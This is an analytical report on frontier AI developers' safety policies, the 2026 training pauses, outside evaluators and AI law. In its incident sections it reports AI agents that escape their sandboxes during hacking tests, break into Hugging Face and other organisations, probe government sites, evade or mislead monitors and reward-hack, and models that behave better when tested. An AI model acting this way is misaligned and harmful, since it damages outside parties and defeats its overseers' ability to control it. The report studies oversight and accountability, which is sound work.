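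Some of the goals have produced results. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. It had only moderate confidence that it would succeed by 1 January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company built an automated system, compared its findings with those from bounties run between April and September, and completed the goal on 6 October. Anthropic solved this hard research problem almost three months early without any threat to stop training, although it judged the result itself.

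In the other replacement, the risk report, Anthropic must acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from rivals' models. If the company relies on that comparison to go ahead while the industry-wide risk is high, it must also describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. METR reviewed public and private versions of the August 2026 report and found that the public one "overall understates" how much Anthropic's progress had accelerated, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

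GovAI thought that, on balance, being honest about constraints was better than keeping commitments Anthropic would not follow. It also worried that other developers would use Anthropic's example as an excuse to weaken their own rules without offering anything comparable.

### What Anthropic still promises if it is ahead

Version 3.4 requires Anthropic, if it clearly leads, to delay the development and release of models that have crossed the automated research threshold. The delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes its lead is significant.

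The promised delay therefore cannot last longer than the lead. If Anthropic were three months ahead and needed five months to finish its safeguards, the promise would expire with two months of work left. Leading American developers are often only a few months apart, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, so even a company that kept this promise might never wait long.

The duty also applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can show that it has contained catastrophic risk. Anthropic must then match those competitors' overall safety before going on. This condition gets harder to satisfy as the number of competitors rises, because one careless or secretive rival is enough to release Anthropic from the duty. If there were four competitors, and Anthropic were 80% sure about each of them independently, it would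 be only 41% sure about all four (0.8⁴).

Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether either situation applies. Under these promises, not knowing what rivals are doing gives it a reason to continue, whereas the old pledge treated uncertainty about its own safeguards as a reason to stop. Anthropic also makes a weaker promise that if a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up, though it will not necessarily delay anything.

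In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit. It used that freedom in November 2026, when it postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI replaced its 2023 framework on 15 April 2025. The old framework barred the release of any model that scored above medium risk after safeguards were applied. Under the new one, OpenAI has to judge the safeguards sufficient instead of rescoring the model with them in place. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would now consider releasing high-risk models with suitable precautions, having previously refused to release anything above medium. This makes the change sound larger than it was, because the old limit already took safeguards into account.

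OpenAI said it wanted to focus more sharply on the most important risks and strengthen the requirements for reducing them. It removed the low and medium levels and added categories for models that could copy themselves or conceal their abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted with approval that the new text also dealt prominently with misaligned models in use inside the company, which the old text had barely mentioned.

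OpenAI also stopped testing specifically for persuasion, one of the two dangers it had used as worked examples in 2023. Instead, it would rely on its terms of service, which restrict political campaigning and lobbying, and on monitoring for misuse after release. Axios noted that OpenAI's recent models had already scored medium for persuasion. The old framework didn't allow the release of models that scored higher, so OpenAI might have had to add safeguards to a slightly more persuasive model or withhold it.

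Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to the dangers its framework covers in September 2025. OpenAI returned to the subject in 2026, when its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote with legal requirements in mind, included a heading for harmful manipulation. OpenAI may have been right in 2025 that persuasion needs a different response from bioweapons, but persuasion evidently remained a risk that a developer should assess.

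The most disputed addition to OpenAI's framework allows the company to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and publicly announce the change. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Fortune read the clause as allowing OpenAI to release even a model with critical risk if a competitor had already released a similar one.

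These conditions are better than nothing, particularly the public announcement, which would let outsiders challenge OpenAI's reasoning. But OpenAI could easily keep its safeguards stronger than a rival's if the rival had almost none. If several companies had such a clause, each could cite the last one to loosen its rules, and safeguards across the industry could weaken in small steps even though each company stayed slightly safer than the one it was copying.

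Google DeepMind made a similar reservation two months before OpenAI. In the February 2025 version of its framework, it said that some safeguards benefit society much less unless all relevant developers adopt them, and that its own adoption might depend on whether others did the same. According to Semafor, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no single company can slow AI development without help from regulators. Otherwise, Google DeepMind has mostly added to its framework. In 2025 it set out recommended security levels and an approach to models that deceive their developers, and in April 2026 it introduced its Tracked Capability Levels.

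### Promises missed while the text stood

In July 2023, Google and other companies promised the White House that they would publish a report on each significant new model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without one, and published a short model card about three weeks later. Google said the first release was experimental, but people outside the company were already using the model, and the label did not change any risk to them. If a company owes a safety document only once a release is no longer experimental, it can decide when the document is due.

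In 2024, Anthropic listed four failures to follow its own rules. It responded to three of them partly by rewriting the requirement it had missed. It lengthened the test interval, clarified the ambiguous rule on replacing tests, and dropped the sixfold margin. It responded to the fourth, gaps in testing technique, only by improving its tracking.

Anthropic also committed in 2023 to define the next safety level in advance, so that it would have rules ready for more dangerous models. In March 2025, it dropped the commitment to define the tests for that level, less than two months before it released its first model under ASL-3. Because Anthropic dropped the commitment before it could break it, an outsider looking only for violations would have found none.

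### Learning from experience or giving way to competition

The two usual explanations for these changes are that companies learned which rules worked and that competition made the strict ones too hard to keep. Anthropic partly accepts the second explanation, since it cited its competitors' behaviour as a reason for version 3.0. People disagree about whether the other changes also reflected lessons learned, and whether dropping the pledge was a reasonable response to competition or giving in to it.

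The critics' best evidence is the timing of the changes. Anthropic narrowed the insider rule eight days before it first used ASL-3. OpenAI dropped persuasion when its models were already at the highest score it allowed for release. Anthropic released version 3.0 two weeks after it said that its AI research threshold was getting harder to rule out. In late May 2026 it revised its threshold for novel weapons to match the threat more closely, and in June it found that Mythos 5 had not reached that threshold. It is unclear from the changelog whether the revision made the threshold harder to reach.

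But people also discover what is wrong with a rule when they first have to apply it, so honest revisions would cluster around the same dates. A better test of a revision is whether the company learned something it could not have known earlier. Anthropic could not have known in 2023 that three-month intervals would lead to rushed tests, or that laboratory trials would be out of date when they finished. It could have known that employees might steal a model, and neither the argument for excluding them nor the argument about competitors needed new evidence. Anthropic staff had been pressing for a change like version 3.0 since early 2025, so version 3.0 was probably not a sudden reaction to one release, but that does not show that they had learned anything new about competitors.

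Anthropic's revisions are less balanced than their numbers suggest. In the table, five loosen the policy and four tighten it, but two of those four added thresholds that the company's models had not yet reached, and version 3.0 then removed the promise to stop that backed them. The other two concern disclosure and outside review. Most of the loosening affects the protections Anthropic must have before it trains or releases a model. Overall, Anthropic now discloses more about its risks and has more freedom to take them. That is roughly what one would expect from a company that wants to be careful but also needs to keep up with its competitors.

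There is still a good argument that the old pledge did harm, because if declaring a threshold crossed means stopping work, everyone involved has a strong reason to find that the model falls just short. In November 2026, after dropping the pledge, Anthropic declared its automated research threshold met. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the company activated this part of its policy shortly before its stock market listing, an awkward time to announce that a model might be more dangerous. The lower penalty may have made Anthropic more candid, but it also means the declaration had much milder consequences than it would have had a year earlier, when the company would have had to stop unless it had adequate safeguards.

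If Anthropic objects only to acting alone, it should welcome rules that bind every developer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called for legislation including speed limits on AI improving itself, though he still regards a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable. Mathur reports that his proposal would let regulators block training as well as releases if the risks were unacceptable. This is hard to explain if Anthropic dropped its pledge merely to be free of restraint. But a draft bill that Anthropic had earlier shared with Congress would have overridden significant parts of state law and, according to Calvin, made it extremely difficult for the federal government to block a dangerous system. Anthropic's choice of which proposal to lobby for will be better evidence of its motives than another revision of its own policy.

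## Pauses, withheld releases and the incidents of 2026

Anthropic first held back a model before it had a written policy on doing so. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of selling it. No rule required this, and Claude had not harmed anyone. The decision was probably expensive, because OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and became the best-known company in the field. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, after rival models were already on sale.

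In July 2025 Sam Altman indefinitely delayed an OpenAI model whose weights the company planned to publish, citing safety, but the delay lasted less than a month. Extra testing is especially valuable for such a model because a company cannot take published weights back. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety* notes that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had unveiled a large rival model hours before the announcement, which gave OpenAI more reason not to wait.

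Developers paused far more work in 2026, usually because something had already gone wrong. Much of that work involved models that were not available to customers.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. The models were working as agents, carrying out long tasks with software tools, and OpenAI had disabled some of their safeguards for the test. They escaped their sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and then Hugging Face's. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model that the company never intended to release did most of this.

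OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent exchanging messages and accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a hacking test. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. Two weeks later, agents had gained access to Hugging Face's systems.

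OpenAI had another chance on 5 July. Agents had overloaded an internal service, and responders found that the agents had also gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline and blocked the routes it knew about. It resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

Some of these decisions are easier to understand given that hacking tests produce strange behaviour on a network. But staff had known since May that agents were communicating, and the leaders in charge of incident response still did not understand this in July. Also in May, OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework, with sections on detecting critical safety incidents, reporting them to outsiders, and who is responsible for managing risk. Such procedures don't help much if the people who see the first signs of an incident do not recognise them.

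Hugging Face detected the attack itself. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement and told the public on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI received the alert that exposed its agents' activity on 19 July. It connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July and disclosed its role on 21 July.

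OpenAI later estimated that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI improved the system during the investigation using what it had learned about the agents' behaviour. An earlier version already covered many training runs and most internal coding work, but OpenAI had not applied it to these tests.

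OpenAI has also changed how it responds to alerts. If the monitors find a likely violation of an important security boundary, the safety, security and research teams must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, the default was to let a run continue. The new rule would probably have stopped the June run, since the responders had confirmed that the alert was real. OpenAI is also clarifying who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which suggests that staff had not always known.

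### What the companies stopped

The table lists the main pauses in 2026.

| When | What stopped | Why | Had outsiders already suffered harm? | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic: changes to the environments it uses in training | Too many faulty environments | Not that Anthropic then knew | About a month |
| July | OpenAI: use of frontier models with certain tools in its research clusters | Hugging Face breach | Yes | Until OpenAI had cleared each type of work |
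| July to August | OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Hugging Face breach | Yes | Two weeks |
| July to August | Anthropic: outside hacking tests of unreleased models | Breaches during tests | Yes | Under six weeks |
| July to August | Anthropic: higher-risk training environments | Breaches during tests | Yes | Several weeks, and longer for some |
| August | OpenAI: work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements | Possible Critical cyber ability | Not from Astra | Until the work met the requirements |
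| Until 28 August | OpenAI: its largest planned training run | New safety and security requirements | Yes | Still on hold on 18 August |
| September | OpenAI: training and internal use of its most capable models | A model gained limited internet access | Agents had probed government sites | 11 days |
| November | Anthropic: training of its next model | Better safeguards | None known to have prompted it | At least six weeks |

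OpenAI announced its pauses as company decisions, without naming the person or committee that made them. Only the Astra pause clearly followed from a threshold. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards, and that OpenAI had voluntarily told the White House about the delay. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) noted that this may be the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability. Astra went on sale 27 days after OpenAI announced the pause.

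The costs are hard to establish. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no figure. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites experts who thought the computing power for the investigation had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Lost time could easily matter more. For example, a two-week delay to a new model that would earn a hypothetical $500 million a month would postpone about $250 million in revenue.

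OpenAI paused only part of its work. Smaller training runs, evaluations and work on customer products continued through August, and some staff moved to other work. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had shifted resources towards safety.

The September pause was broader but shorter. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* linked it to agents that had probed government websites in unexpected ways. OpenAI attributed the pause to a research model that had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its defences. The agents escaped their sandboxes and reached the internet through flaws that OpenAI then fixed.

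The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This claim is limited, since a capable agent may find a route that is not trivial. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, so outsiders could not question the new safeguards before the company began to rely on them.

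The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, gave a reason for such questions. In a pilot review earlier in the year, they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

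Some decisions concerned finished or nearly finished products. In late September The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This was a bigger sacrifice than postponing an experiment. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the same month that his company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, but implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

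### How Anthropic found its own breaches

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began searching the records of its hacking tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and stopped all such tests the same day. By 24 July it had found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. It notified them on 27 July, after a weekend, and published its findings on 30 July.

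The tests took place in environments run by Irregular, which also tests models for OpenAI. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. In the most serious case, a model obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of an organisation's data. Outside testing, which is usually a check on a developer's judgement, created a risk here that neither company was monitoring.

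The breaches would have been easy to miss because they occurred in only six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic searched, or about one in 23,500. Before this search, Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran but had generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. A random 1% sample of these runs would have had about a 6% chance (1 − 0.99⁶) of including at least one of the six, and a 10% sample would have had about a 47% chance.

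In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth breach, which dated from January 2026 and had gone unnoticed for roughly seven months. The company's first search had overlooked the records containing it. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious.

Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it had called them closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models appeared to believe that everything they attacked was part of a simulation. After experiments on the records, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. It regretted relying so heavily on what the models said they believed.

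Anthropic found that one of its new monitors would have missed the breach by Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the targets were simulated. Another system, which blocks dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour. OpenAI's monitors also read a model's reasoning, so mistaken reasoning might mislead them too, although they check the model's actions as well.

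*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes steps the company had taken earlier in the year. In February it discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after noticing signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards without properly doing its task. During the April freeze it found problems in more than 10% of its training environments. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused work on most new features. In these efforts, Anthropic overlooked hacking tests, especially those run by outsiders.

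Anthropic was slower to mention its summer pause in training. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its own higher-risk training environments for several weeks. That pause was narrower than OpenAI's, but it had probably begun before Axios published the claim.

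### Why most thresholds did not catch these risks

The research model behind most of the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI did not intend to release, was about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI had rated High. A High rating requires safeguards only before release, so it gave little protection against what the research model did in a test.

OpenAI's rule for internal models that combine High cyber ability with long-range autonomy might have applied. Agents that pursued the same goal for days seem to have had considerable autonomy, but OpenAI had no robust test for it.

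Anthropic's thresholds fitted the risk even less well, since none of the four in its policy is specifically about cyberattacks. The nearest covers misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and mainly calls for disclosure. In August Anthropic raised its estimate of that risk from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

A developer usually has to remove some safeguards to find out how dangerous a model is. If safeguards are required only after the test, the test can be the most dangerous step before release. A developer can avoid this problem by assuming that a new model is at least as dangerous as the last one until tests show otherwise. OpenAI now does something similar by requiring monitoring whenever a model as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or a test.

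Capability thresholds also don't measure a model's inclinations, which these breaches depended on. OpenAI put models in a simulated version of the test behind the Hugging Face breach, with production safeguards off. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of the tests, but the more capable Astra never did (OpenAI reported both results before releasing Astra). A capability threshold would rank Astra as more dangerous, which is right for misuse but a poor guide to which model was more likely to attack someone without being asked.

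Anthropic's pre-release tests of its models' inclinations did not show that they would behave so badly. When Anthropic later simulated the situation in which Mythos 5 had broken into real systems, the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic was unsure how well a simulation predicts real-world behaviour.

A company can also cross a threshold, build the required safeguard and then fail to apply it everywhere. The Next Web reported that for eleven months, until April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on 133 million conversations with contractors. The Next Web considered this the most serious disclosure in Anthropic's August risk report. Contractors are a much smaller group than the public and better known to the company, but the filters could still have stopped any who sought help with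 such weapons.

The same report revealed a model that Anthropic calls Model 2, which is more capable than Mythos 5 (SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026)). Anthropic has no plans to release it. Release rules never apply to a model like this, however much a company uses it internally. Anthropic may have to assess the risk of such a model separately, but that duty does not require it to stop using the model.

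OpenAI has accepted that its rules were incomplete. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company would rewrite its framework, and the new version is meant to cover safeguards in training as well as in release.

### Voluntary restraint or a late reaction

The best evidence for the companies' good faith is how much they disclosed. Anthropic went looking for breaches that two of its three victims had not noticed when it contacted them. If it had kept quiet, probably nobody would have found out for a long time. Both companies also described decisions that made them look careless, such as OpenAI's advice in June to let the run continue.

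The pauses are more mixed evidence. Anthropic's February and April decisions and OpenAI's Astra pause came from the companies' own tests, and a company that cared only about speed would not have made them. But OpenAI's longest pauses followed a breach that the victim had already made public, and Anthropic's summer pauses came after it discovered that its models had attacked outsiders.

Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, criticised Anthropic's handling of the breaches in a letter to the company on 2 September. He noted that the earliest breach then known had gone undetected for about three months, and that Anthropic had begun its review only after OpenAI's disclosure. He saw no sign that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the breaches. He also complained that the company had not fully explained when staff must report an incident to leaders, victims or the government, and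 asked whether it could now affirm that there had been only three breaches. Anthropic disclosed a fourth soon afterwards.

In late June, OpenAI's staff knew that agents were misbehaving but knew of no victim, and they let the test run. When there was a victim in July, the company stopped a great deal of valuable work. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described the earlier episodes as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The comparison is rough, but harm to an outsider and the resulting publicity probably changed what the company was willing to stop for.

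By September OpenAI was acting sooner. It halted work on its most capable models after an escape that it said it had contained. This was much closer to what it should have done in June. But the escape came only about three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest training run under stricter requirements, so those requirements were not enough. By late October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions as a result of reviewing its agents' past activity. The number is embarrassing for OpenAI, which could have kept it lower by doing a less thorough review.

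## Outside reviewers, auditors and the law

When OpenAI's agents misbehaved in a hacking test in June 2026, everyone who could have stopped the test worked for OpenAI, and they let it run. Outsiders can check a developer's judgement in six main ways, which the table lists roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Check | Who picks and pays the reviewer | What the reviewer sees | Does a bad finding stop anything? |
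|---|---|---|---|
| System card | No reviewer; the company writes it | What the company publishes | No |
| Tests by invited evaluators | The company picks them and usually pays private testers; governments fund their own institutes | The model, often shortly before release | Only if the company agrees |
| External review of a risk report | The company picks, with the Trust's approval at Anthropic; METR relies on donations | The report, some internal documents, some staff | Only if the company agrees |
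| Embedded evaluators | The company picks; some evaluators take its money and others do not | Internal models, records and some staff | Only if the company agrees |
| Statutory audit | The company usually picks and pays, within legal limits | Whatever the law entitles the auditor to see | Only if the law attaches a consequence |
| Regulator | A government | Whatever it can legally demand | Yes, within its powers |

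### What outside reviewers have found

Readers of a system card can check the company's reasoning but not its evidence. Invited evaluators can produce their own evidence, but the company decides how to respond to it. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-5.3-Codex even though the UK AI Security Institute had jailbroken it. The institute's results are more credible because it doesn't depend on OpenAI for money, but it has no legal power to delay a release.

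Reviewers of risk reports get more information. METR (2025) received unredacted internal material and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees, when it reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report in October 2025.

METR has disagreed with Anthropic on several points since then. In early 2026 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe through sabotage. METR (2026) reviewed a February version and doubted that Anthropic's tests were sensitive enough, because a model may behave better when it detects a test. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed. METR (2026) then reviewed a March version and agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but thought several supporting claims were weak without more work.

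METR added that it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer who needs that evidence cannot give the same assurance before release. The evidence was also weaker than it seemed, because Anthropic later discovered that one of its models had broken into an outside organisation in January without anybody noticing.

The sharpest disagreement was over automated research. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report rated the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development as very low. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this rating. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) took account of changes METR expected Anthropic to make, but still objected that the argument overlooked how much AI might speed up research before it could fully automate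 it. Six months later, Anthropic declared that its automated research threshold had been met, largely because of this kind of acceleration. METR had found a real gap, but Anthropic was not obliged to act on the finding.

Anthropic has made outside review a more formal part of its policy. When version 3.0 took effect, the company promised only to "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive public reviews of its risk reports, as Zvi noted. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request a review, and it must approve the reviewers. Anthropic's plan for the automated research threshold also includes externally reviewed reports, so review became a more definite commitment once the company declared that threshold met.

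The trustees' approval matters because a company that dislikes a critical review could otherwise hire a more lenient reviewer next time, and the trustees have no financial reason to prefer one. But approving the company's candidate is a weaker check than choosing the reviewer, particularly when most of the trustees come from outside AI safety. At least in METR's case, criticism did not end the relationship, and Anthropic gave METR much deeper access five months after METR rejected the company's reasoning on automated research.

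### Evaluators inside the company

Evaluators who receive only the finished model cannot see what happened while the company was building it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, wanted evaluators to work inside the company with the same access as employees.

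METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the danger from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei pledged to embed independent evaluators at Anthropic, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give evaluators "employee-like access" too.

Anthropic moved first, but its first choice of evaluator was odd. It named the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business Faculty would lead the work, and agreed to pay for it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the two companies already ran a joint business group, and that evaluators argued against this kind of commercial tie in an open letter. Anthropic's own *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially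 or operationally. The joint group does not necessarily make Accenture dependent on Anthropic, but Accenture could lose business if the relationship ended.

METR is a better test of the pledge. From mid-October, six of its employees had Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, excluding customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question without revealing the redacted material. Reuters reported these terms in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Days earlier, it had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, for example, is reviewing the weapons chapter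 of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish.

The first report to come from this access was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. In its spring assessment of four companies, by contrast, METR had said that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where the report noted it. Evaluators with deeper access see more trade secrets, so their published conclusions may be better informed but include less of the supporting evidence.

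On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors.

- Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models covertly work against their developers and whether monitors would notice.
- METR is assessing misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour.
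- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will monitor training runs and help to improve alignment, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

These are credible organisations, but most of the terms fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce stated in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access was not comparable to "employee-level" access. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides on requests for more access. METR's work is narrower than it had proposed, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages.

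OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation existed yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships. That is partly fair, since any company would find it hard to admit outsiders to everything at once, but Altman had made his promise only two months before. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but noted that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling a later White House accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. He also thought Goodfire's part looked like contract work.

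The publication rules matter as much as access. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A research model of that kind caused most of the damage in the Hugging Face breach, so the public might not learn what Transluce had found about it.

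OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release, will receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take complaints to the committee directly. This is probably the most useful term in the agreement, because it lets Transluce bypass the managers whose work it criticises.

Time and money limit all this work. Mother Jones reports that the three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach had six days on site and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, which should help it stay independent. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. Smaller evaluators may find it harder to refuse a developer's money. The computer scientist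 Suresh Venkatasubramanian asked in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) who would pay for the work and what business model could support it.

### What the law requires

A law can require a developer to have a safety framework, to follow its own framework, or to meet a standard someone else set. American state laws mostly impose the first two requirements.

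California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that covers, among other things, their thresholds for catastrophic risk, their safeguards and their use of outside assessors. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. But each developer decides how much of that risk to accept and what safeguards to use.

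A developer can loosen its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. For a company that would lose $250 million by delaying a model for two weeks, the maximum fine for one violation is 0.4% of that loss.

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer counts only if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit it. The Hugging Face breach took place during a test and physically hurt nobody, so a company could argue that it did not have to report an event of this kind.

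New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have set an outside standard by forbidding developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after lawmakers agreed to amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. Its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is shorter than California's, and it sets fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

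The EU AI Act comes closest to setting a standard. It requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to assess and mitigate those risks, whatever the developers' own policies say. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such risks. A code of practice published in July 2025 gives developers a recognised way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

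As in California, signatories write their own frameworks and decide which risks are acceptable. They must also use independent external evaluators, unless the model is as safe as one already assessed or they cannot find anyone qualified. Unlike California, the European Commission can find a company's framework inadequate under the Act even if the company has followed it perfectly. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, appoint experts to test a model, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

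This power is also limited because the Act mainly covers models on the European market. It would probably not apply to a research model that an American company used only in its own laboratory.

None of these laws creates anything like the annual audit of a listed company's accounts. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required a yearly outside audit of whether a developer was following its safety plan, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Two California bills introduced in 2025 dealt with the auditors themselves. AB 1405 proposed requiring AI auditors to enrol with the state and letting the public report their misconduct. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the attorney general license private bodies to certify developers, giving those developers a defence against some lawsuits. However, this scheme would have given developers a reason to choose the most lenient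 certifier.

Companies also pay their financial auditors, but since 2002 US law has barred auditors from selling many consulting services to the listed companies they audit. No comparable rule stops Accenture from both evaluating Anthropic and sharing a business with it.

### Staff who talk to outsiders

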